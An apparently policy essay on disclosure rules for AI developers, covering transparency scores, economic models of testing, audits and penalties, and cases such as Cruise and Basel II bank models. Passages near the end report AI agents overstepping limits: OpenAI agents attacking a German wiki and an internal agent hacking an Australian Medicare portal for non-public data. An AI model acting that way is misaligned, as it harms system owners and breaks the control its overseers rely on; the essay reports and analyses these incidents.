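The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have run since 2023, measures how much AI companies disclose when the law mostly leaves the choice to them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. The researchers award one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company makes public, from its training data to how it enforces its rules for users.

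*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, using their flagship models from around May 2025. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the Index's highest score ever, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. If suspicion of silent companies had pushed them all to disclose, the scores would be bunched near the top.

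The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, which received 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. This matters for the scores because some of the progress in 2024 came from the researchers' requests, which led companies to publish information for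 the first time on an average of nearly 17 indicators each.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to incentives, because capability scores help to sell a model while risk results could invite lawsuits. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the other nine companies ran no risk tests, ran them and kept the results private, or published them late. As in Dye's model, any company that had bad results benefits from this uncertainty.

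xAI and Midjourney went further. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that they shared nothing about their models' risks or about the steps they take to reduce them. In theory customers should have drawn the worst conclusion and left.

Companies withhold information, especially about training, partly because publishing it could hurt them. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and that companies believe their investment in computing gives them an edge. But IBM earned every available point for information about the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that a company's own choices matter more than industry-wide pressures.

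That inference may be too strong, because IBM had less to lose. It put the total cost of a Granite 3 model at about $10 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions. The companies thought to use the most computing power for training are also the most secretive about how much they use. IBM's score shows that near-complete openness is possible, but not that a company at the frontier could manage it without losing much.

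The type of customer may also matter. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers probably ask harder questions than consumers, which is how unravelling is supposed to work. The evidence is thin, though, because Amazon, the fourth company in that group, scored only 39.

### A market for lemons with AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 330 online participants to test whether people would make better choices if developers had to publish more. The title of their paper, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, alludes to the "market for lemons", the economist's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

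Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture showed skin cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The set of systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

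Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did one in three lemons, much as a real system might do well on benchmarks and then fail on unfamiliar data. A final group of 30 people saw the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which identified the good systems with certainty. This group faced the worst market, in which nine in ten systems were lemons.

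Without any disclosure, participants adjusted too little to the number of lemons in the market. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. A randomly chosen system would be right 68% of the time with three lemons, 45% with six and 23% with nine, so people without labels should have delegated in the first market and never in the other two. But participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct them. With the names-only and accuracy-score groups combined, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine.

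The accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. Out of a possible 300 coins per ten decisions, they earned 36 more in the market with three lemons and 24 more in the market with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The gain shrank because a high score became a less reliable sign of a good system. With three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good. With nine, only one in four was, so even someone who used the score perfectly would usually have picked a lemon.

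Full disclosure in that last market raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, and participants almost always avoided the lemons. They could see which system would be right nine times out of ten, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned an average of 147 coins less each than if they had always delegated.

The sellers in this experiment were computer-generated and could not choose what to reveal, so it did not test whether firms would disclose voluntarily. It does show that incomplete information can help people a great deal when most products with a good label deserve it. The capability scores that nearly every AI company publishes resemble the accuracy label. No company in the Index publishes how much its training data overlaps with its tests, so buyers cannot tell which high scores reflect memorised answers.

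### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If a firm's knowledge is fixed, as in all of the comparisons so far, a duty to disclose looks useful because voluntary disclosure leaves the worst firms hidden. But a duty may also reduce what firms choose to find out, which is the strongest economic objection to it.

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman suggested informally in 1978 that people acquire less information when they have to disclose it, and Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite later modelled testing and disclosure together in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In an invented example of this objection to compulsory disclosure, a product has a 0.8 chance of being safe. It earns the firm 100 if the firm shows that it is safe and 20 if buyers learn that it is dangerous. If buyers know that nobody has tested it, it earns the average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. A test costs 2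 and shows whether the product is safe.

Suppose the law requires firms to disclose any test results they have. A firm that tests will earn either 100 or 20, averaging 84, so after paying 2 for the test it expects 82. A firm that does not test discloses nothing, and buyers who trust that the law works conclude that it has no results, so it earns 84. The firm therefore does not test, and nobody learns whether the product is safe.

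If silence is legal, buyers still expect firms to test, so they treat silence as bad news and pay only 20. A firm that tests still expects 82, while one that does not test gets 20 because it cannot prove its ignorance, so the firm tests. If the product is safe, the firm publishes the result. If it is dangerous, the firm stays silent and buyers infer this from its silence. Buyers therefore learn whether the product is safe, which they do not learn under a duty to disclose.

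The firm would test even if buyers were far too trusting. Suppose they assumed that every product without a published result was untested, and paid 84 for it. A firm that tested could then sell for 100 after publishing a good result and for 84 after hiding a bad one. It would expect 94.8 after paying for the test, again more than the 84 it would get without testing. But it would keep bad results to itself, and buyers would pay 84 for products it knew to be dangerous. This may be the more realistic version of voluntary disclosure, given how people in Jin and colleagues' experiment interpreted silence.

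Polinsky and Shavell built a fuller model in which testing costs vary across firms and some firms never test. They confirm that firms gain more from testing when they may keep the results to themselves, because a firm with a bad result can pass for an untested one, and an untested firm suffers from the suspicion that it is hiding a bad result. Whether voluntary or compulsory disclosure is better for society depends on the values used in the model, and they found no simple rule for predicting which.

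Two of their numerical examples show that either regime can be better for society. In both, nine buyers in ten value a product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6, and a test costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. If the probability of the lower harm is 0.8, the same firms test under both regimes. Compulsory disclosure is then better, with an average benefit to society of 0.79 per buyer against 0.70, because buyers also learn the bad results. If the probability is 0.25, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm that must disclose the result and 0.218 to one that need not. The firms that can test for 0.2 therefore do so only when disclosure is voluntary, and voluntary disclosure has the slightly higher benefit, 0.163 against 0.15.

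Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) had been more favourable to compulsion. In its model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information, and a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, as when someone investigates whether a piece of land is worth more than its owner thinks. Spending can become excessive in the invented example because, once buyers treat silence as proof of danger, the firm would pay up to 64 for the test even if the result prevented no harm.

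In the 2006 working-paper version of their article, Polinsky and Shavell trace the disagreement to an assumption about prices. Sellers in the 1994 model can charge each buyer everything the product is worth to that buyer, so they gain from information exactly as much as society does. Real firms usually capture less of that value, so they have too little reason to test when they must disclose.

The objection also weakens if the firm can fix what it finds. If the firm in the example can repair a dangerous product for 30 and then sell it as safe, testing under a disclosure duty is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 92, more than the 84 from staying ignorant. The firm tests as long as a repair costs less than 70. This suggests that a disclosure duty would do little to discourage AI developers from testing for faults they can patch, but would do more to discourage tests that might force them to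 retrain or abandon a model.

Voluntary disclosure also does not encourage testing when the harm falls on strangers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers suffer the harm, so they pay less for a product they suspect is harmful. But a customer who uses an AI system to write software loses nothing if the same system helps someone else make a pathogen. If customers do not care about that harm, the product earns 100 whatever a test might show, and a firm that may keep silent has no commercial reason to test. Voluntary disclosure then loses its main advantage, unless regulators, insurers or investors penalize firms that keep silent.

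Developers run some tests for their own use, to decide how to train a model or which safeguards it needs. If a duty to disclose required them to report bad results to a regulator that could block a release, some might choose not to run these tests.

### Requiring the test as well

All these versions of the objection assume that the firm may choose whether to test. A law can remove that choice.

| Rule | Firm tests | Firm does not test | Result |
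|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose results, testing optional | 82 | 84 | No test |
| Silence allowed, buyers suspicious | 82 | 20 | Test |
| Duty to test and disclose | 82 | Illegal | Test |

If firms must both test and disclose, the outcome no longer depends on whether buyers are suspicious enough. The firm is worse off by 2, the cost of the test. Society gains if the test prevents more than 2 in expected harm, or more than 10 for each dangerous product it finds. The objection therefore applies to a duty to disclose on its own, and adding a duty to test resolves it. Chemicals law already includes such duties, and AI laws differ in which tests they require.

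Polinsky and Shavell agree that making firms disclose test results would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do it well. They give two examples from US product rules. Bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

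The same difficulty is likely to be worse for AI, where a test result depends heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out a dangerous capability. Suppose a careless test passes half of the dangerous products and nobody outside can tell that it was careless. The firm then expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 before the cost of the test, compared with 84 from a good one. Unless a duty to test includes a minimum standard of effort and someone can check that firms meet it, it will reward firms for tests that find little. Still, the public may learn more from an imperfect required test than from a thorough one that the developer is free to hide.

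Firms can also avoid creating written evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when no law requires developers in safety-critical fields to document dangers, they have an incentive to suppress such records, which could be used to hold them accountable. So the chilling effect that economists attribute to disclosure duties already exists without one. The paper proposes requiring the documentation and opening it to outside scrutiny. The public and the courts could then judge how well a developer managed its risks, and a careful developer would benefit from having a good record.

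### When liability makes disclosure rules matter less

The choice between voluntary and compulsory disclosure also depends on who pays when a product causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare two common rules. Under one, negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In their model, firms take exactly the care that courts demand, so they never have to pay. Buyers still bear the harm and want to know about it. As before, either disclosure regime may be better.

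Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and compulsory disclosure are then equivalent. Buyers expect full compensation, so the risk does not affect what they will pay, and a firm gains nothing by hiding it.

In the invented example, buyers would pay 100 for any product. A dangerous one would cost the firm 80 in damages, leaving it with the same 20 as before, but the loss now comes from the harm and not from publishing the test result. The firm still has a reason to test if it can act on what it learns. If a repair costs 30, testing saves the firm 50 when the product is dangerous. That happens one time in five, so the expected saving is 10, and the test costs 2. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, firms use the information to set prices, so riskier products cost more and fewer people buy them. The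 incentive to test may still be too weak or too strong.

Firms may even want to publish bad news under strict liability. If customers can reduce the danger by using a product carefully, a firm that has to pay for accidents gains by telling them how.

The equivalence depends on full payment, which is doubtful for the most serious AI risks. A start-up that could not pay for a $20 billion disaster would still have some reason to hide the risk, and so would any developer that expected victims to be unable to trace the harm to its model. The result also concerns buyers, who can accept money in place of information. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know about the danger before anyone gets hurt.

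## Making disclosures truthful: rewards, audits and penalties

The unravelling argument assumes that firms may stay silent but cannot lie. Lawmakers cannot take that for granted. If a law orders a developer to report its test results and nobody can check the report, the developer can write whatever suits it, so the regulator cannot rely on the report. Economists have studied how to get true answers from a better-informed party by paying for them, checking some of them, or punishing false ones.

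### Paying for the truth

The theory of rewards comes from the regulation of utilities. A power company knows its costs better than the regulator that sets its prices, and it gains by exaggerating those costs. Baron and Myerson worked out the regulator's best response in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982).

Suppose a firm's cost per unit is either 10 or 15, and only the firm knows which. A regulator that needs the supply has to offer at least 15, in case the cost is high. If it pays 15, a low-cost firm keeps 5 on each unit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm earns it only by knowing something the regulator does not. Asking the firm for its cost does not remove the rent, since a firm that admitted to a cost of 10 would lose the 5.

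The regulator can shrink the rent by buying less from firms that report a high cost. If it buys 100 units at 15 from any such firm, a low-cost firm can earn 500 by lying, so the regulator must let it earn 500 for telling the truth. If the regulator buys only 60 units at that price, the low-cost firm can earn only 300 by lying, and the regulator can get the truth from it by paying 1,300 for 100 units instead of 1,500. But when the cost really is high, the public goes without 40 units it may have wanted. Baron and Myerson's best policy balances that loss against the saving.

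*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) models a regulator who can see what a firm finally spent but not how hard it tried to save money. The regulator does best by offering a choice of contracts, and each firm's choice reveals what it knows about its costs. Firms that expect low costs choose something close to a fixed price and keep most of what they save. Firms that expect high costs choose a contract that reimburses most of their spending but leaves them little profit.

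Rewarding disclosure works badly for catastrophic risk because a safety regulator needs developers to report bad news, whereas utilities collect an information rent for revealing that they can produce cheaply. If hiding a dangerous test result is worth $100 million to a developer, the reward for reporting it would have to be at least that large. A developer with a safe model could then call it dangerous, delay the release and collect the same money. The government would also be paying careless developers for dangers they had created.

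Laffont and Tirole's contracts also depend on costs that eventually appear in the accounts. A model with a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster has a 99% chance of getting through its first year looking just like a safe one, so the regulator will usually have no recorded cost on which to base a payment afterwards.

A regulator could instead offer lighter inspections or a wider release to developers that report good safety results. But developers already have strong reasons to claim good results, so someone would still have to check those claims.

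### Checking the claims that favour the firm

Checking every report is expensive, and Townsend showed in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) that it is often unnecessary. In costly state verification, one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for an inspection.

Suppose an investor lends to a business whose return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner sees the return. They sign an ordinary debt contract with a repayment of 60. If the owner pays the 60, the investor has no reason to inspect the books. If the owner claims to have only 40, the investor inspects the business and takes whatever is there, as happens in bankruptcy. An owner who has 80 gains nothing by claiming 40, because the claim triggers an inspection. The investor therefore inspects only when the return is below 60, which happens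 60% of the time, and never loses money to a lie.

Baron and Besanko (1984) applied the idea to regulated firms in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*. The regulator should audit only firms that report high costs, since those reports raise the price. In the example with costs of 10 and 15, a low-cost firm gains 5 per unit by lying. If being caught costs it 25 per unit, the regulator has to audit only one high-cost report in five, because the expected loss (0.2 × 25 = 5) then equals the gain from lying.

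Regulators should focus their checks on developers' claims that a model is safe, because those are the claims that benefit the developer. A developer that reports that its model gives real help with biological weapons is accepting delay and expense, so a regulator can usually take its word for it. A company might still exaggerate a danger to impress investors or to bring on rules that hurt smaller rivals, but the harm from a false alarm is mostly financial, whereas a false claim of safety could lead to deaths.

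A developer can also benefit from not reporting incidents. Where the law requires reports, filing none for a year amounts to claiming that nothing went wrong. An auditor who reads only submitted reports will never test that claim, so some audits have to start from the developer's internal logs.

In Townsend's model, inspections always reveal the truth, but AI audits will sometimes miss false claims. The chance of catching a false safety claim is the chance that it is audited multiplied by the chance that the audit exposes it. If audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine, a regulator that wants to catch half of all false claims has to audit 62.5% of safety claims. If audits expose 40%, the regulator cannot catch half even by auditing every claim. Auditors' skill at eliciting an AI model's capabilities therefore matters as much as the number of audits.

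A bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would allow some targeting of assessments. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or after a serious incident.

### When a penalty makes honesty pay

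Let g be what a developer gains by hiding a result, p the probability that the authorities find out, and F the penalty. On money alone, honesty pays when

pF ≥ g

The reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the opening section's example, early release is worth $100 million to the developer. Suppose the developer keeps that gain even if caught.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as legislators passed it, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover false statements about catastrophic risk, missing documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that gained $100 million by hiding the result once would keep $99 million even if it were certain to be caught. To recover the full gain, the state would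 have to prove 34 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each. New York's RAISE Act has the same two caps, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The FRONTIER bill also has a limit of $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. A violation that lasts 200 days could bring a $200 million penalty, so a developer does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is at least 50%. That calculation applies to a developer that fails to publish a report or refuses an assessor access, but it may not apply to one that makes a false statement. The bill does not settle whether a false statement is a new violation every day until the developer corrects it. If a court counted only the day of publication, the maximum penalty would fall to $1 million.

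Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include intentionally or negligently withholding documents that the Commission has requested or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

| Law or bill | Highest penalty | Chance of discovery needed to deter a $100 million gain |
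|---|---|---|
| California, New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| FRONTIER bill, violation lasting 200 days | $200 million | 50% |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | Even 100% is too low |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 17% |
| EU, turnover of $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.8% |

The EU's formula suits large companies better than start-ups. The fine reaches $100 million only when turnover passes about $3.3 billion, and a start-up can have a dangerous model long before its turnover is that high.

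These are also maximum penalties. If authorities typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, the FRONTIER bill's $200 million would fall to $50 million and no longer deter, and the EU would need a 67% chance of discovery to deter the company with $20 billion in turnover. But a developer caught lying may also lose customers or face lawsuits or a court injunction, so the state caps look weak mainly if the fine is all the developer fears.

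Under the FRONTIER bill, disobeying an emergency order to suspend a model carries much harsher penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. But the government can issue such an order only if it knows about the danger, and hiding the danger would carry only the ordinary penalty.

### Honest mistakes and late confessions

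In principle, regulators could save money on detection by raising penalties, since a fine ten times as large would deter equally well with a tenth of the chance of discovery. But some developers could not pay, as in Trout's example of a $20 billion disaster, and authorities sometimes punish honest firms.

Let q be the probability that an honest developer is punished by mistake. A developer then does at least as well by being honest only if (p − q)F ≥ g. With a penalty of $200 million, a 60% chance of catching a liar and a 20% chance of wrongly punishing an honest firm, lying raises the expected penalty by $80 million, too little to deter a lie worth $100 million. Suppose an exception for honest mistakes cuts q to 2% but lets a few more liars escape, so that p falls to 55%. Lying then raises the expected penalty by $106 million, which is enough to deter the same lie.

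This is the argument for good-faith exceptions. The Illinois act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's law and the FRONTIER bill have similar exceptions, but the bill's ban is narrower, covering only knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies a new model. Under the bill, the largest developers must also send the Commerce Department a report after each independent assessment. A separate clause penalises any material misrepresentation or omission in that report, without requiring proof that the developer knew of it.

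A knowledge requirement protects honest developers, but it also rewards those that avoid testing, because a company that never ran a test cannot knowingly misstate the result. The same incentive leads firms to stop testing when they only have a duty to disclose, and the obvious remedy is again a duty to test. The Illinois wording helps a little, because a court could find it unreasonable to call an untested model safe.

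A law can also reduce penalties for firms that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer has earned $100 million from a concealed violation and faces a 20% chance of a $200 million penalty, an expected loss of $40 million. If the law sets a $39 million fine for firms that confess, the developer will confess. Because that fine is close to the expected loss, the offer hardly makes committing the violation more attractive. Investigators can concentrate on firms that have not confessed, and the regulator learns of every such violation instead of one in five.

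For safety, early warning may matter more than the savings on investigators, because someone can then repair the fault. The penalty discount for confessing has to be bigger while the developer is still profiting from the secret, since confessing also means giving up future profits.

Daily penalties without a discount can work against this. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer that has hidden an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million if it reports now. If it keeps quiet for another 100 days with a 20% chance of discovery, it expects to pay $40 million. The amount it risks by reporting grows with each day it waits. The bill's figures are upper limits, so prosecutors could be lenient, but a developer cannot count on that. Illinois likewise sets the same cap for a late report as for no report, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

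### Records and insiders

Penalties and audits both depend on evidence that the developer creates. The Illinois act requires large developers to keep the unredacted report of each yearly audit for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and to keep anything they redact from a published document for five years. The FRONTIER bill has similar rules and would also require the largest developers and their assessors to keep the materials behind each assessment for at least five years.

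None of these rules clearly covers the raw log of a test if the developer disliked the result and never mentioned the test to an assessor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time, oversight under the FRONTIER bill would begin too late. A duty to log each safety test when it starts would close much of this gap, because anyone checking the log could then see that a result was missing.

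Employees can reveal what the records omit. If 20 people know about a concealed result and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a $200 million penalty, that would deter the lie worth $100 million. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that at least one reports falls to 18%, which is too low to deter the lie.

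The Illinois act forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

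California's law also protects whistleblowers, while the FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower section. The bill would override many state rules on AI disclosure and incident reporting, though not general laws that do not target AI developers. It is less clear whether the AI-specific whistleblower clauses in state laws would remain in force.

An incident in 2026 suggests why such protection matters. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the allegation about executives. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but the public first learned of the attack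 through journalists and staff.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects people who report securities fraud and also pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The same scheme would pay nothing for reporting a first violation of the Illinois act, because the penalty could not exceed $1 million.

### Cruise's crash report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video, but did not mention the dragging. The company also left it out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

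Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish a deliberate plan to deceive. Staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but a bad internet connection interfered with the playback. The number of people who knew is a reason for caution about the whistleblower arithmetic above, because colleagues who share a culture, or who each assume that someone else has spoken up, do not decide independently.

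California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA obtained a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The total of about $2.1 million is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. California suspended them three weeks after the crash, citing the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation of their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It is hard to separate the harm Cruise suffered for the concealment from the harm it suffered for the crash, but regulators had a permit to take away.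 Most AI developers need no permit to release a model, so regulators have to rely more on fines to deter concealment.

### OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of these events based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

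OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August after reviewing billions of past agent runs, which was possible only because the company had kept the records. On 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay.

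In the email, OpenAI described how the model had got in and what kinds of files it had read, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Yet the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the breach to 18 July, probably a slip for 18 June, which was the date in the United States when the breach happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

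The American reporting rules would have done little to speed this up. Under the Illinois act, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would almost certainly not have qualified. The FRONTIER bill has no such condition. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August, and OpenAI could have faced penalties of up to $26 million for the 26 days until the email. But OpenAI would have had to send that report to the US Commerce Department. Neither the act nor the bill requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into one of that government's systems.

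Australia's review of the breach examined whether existing penalties were enough to deter such incidents (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Terms of Reference*). In November the government announced a new AI regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents quickly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

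Kaplow and Shavell's argument bears on how to set those penalties. Australian agencies had not detected the breach; the government learned of it because OpenAI looked for it and reported it, though late. A company that expects a heavy fine for reporting late, and little chance of being caught if it doesn't report, will stay silent. A fine for late reporting should therefore rise with the delay but stay well below the expected penalty for concealment, which the government can increase by getting better at finding breaches itself.

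## What happened when banks and aircraft makers assessed themselves

Several regulators have already acted on the argument that firms should judge their own risks because they know them best. The clearest evidence comes from banking, because banks estimate each borrower's chance of default and those estimates can be compared with how many borrowers actually default. Aviation shows how warnings can get lost when a manufacturer's employees do the regulator's checking. The best evidence for self-assessment comes from American carmakers and factories.

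### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. It absorbs losses, and regulators set a minimum because a bank failure also hurts people outside the bank. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for the public, since deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout make borrowing cheap.

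Basel I (1988), the first international rules on bank capital, sorted assets into a few broad groups. A €100 million company loan normally required €8 million of capital, whether the borrower was solid or close to failing, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier firms. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own risk models instead. Its supporters praised it for using what banks knew about their borrowers.

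Under Basel II, a bank using its own models estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by the weight. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a table in the Basel rules, gives example weights that can be used to calculate the capital for a €100 million loan. These weights are for loans on which the bank would lose 45% of the money if the borrower defaulted.

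| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.4 million |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €4.0 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.6 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.4 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €12.0 million |

A bank that reports a 0.25% chance of default when it believes the chance is 0.50% reduces its required capital by €1.6 million, or 29%. The same quarter-point cut saves only about €0.2 million on a borrower with a 5% chance of default, so banks are most tempted to understate risk on borrowers who look safe. This is also hard to detect. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the honest estimate implies five defaults a year and the low one implies two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

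Basel II was much stricter than pure self-certification. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years and had to check the model's estimates against actual defaults every year.

### Two estimates for one borrower

Defaults alone cannot show whether banks deliberately set their estimates of default risk too low, because the 2008 financial crisis would have made honest estimates too low as well. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) addresses this problem by using the gradual rollout of Basel II in Germany. Each bank moved its loan portfolios to the new system one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Before a portfolio moved, the bank still reported default estimates for it, but those estimates did not affect how much capital the bank had to hold.

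Two banks could therefore be lending to the same firm at the same time, one from a portfolio where its estimate of the firm's chance of default determined how much capital it had to hold, and the other from a portfolio where the estimate did not. Both were estimating the same probability, because German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them.

The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the models, but they were the biggest and made about half of the loans. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

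The averages for those 45 banks show the same pattern.

| Loans | Average estimate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate does not set capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which is the most awkward finding for them. Supervisors did not see these rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, but they also found the difference when they compared loans to the same firm.

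Banks underestimated defaults most where doing so reduced their required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. They needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have needed €6.10 if their estimates had matched the defaults. Across all the loans under the new system, Behn and colleagues put the missing capital at roughly €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks were required to hold against the unsecured part. That figure includes errors an honest forecaster would also have made in a recession, so the same-firm comparison is a better measure of how much banks deliberately lowered their estimates. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same firm.

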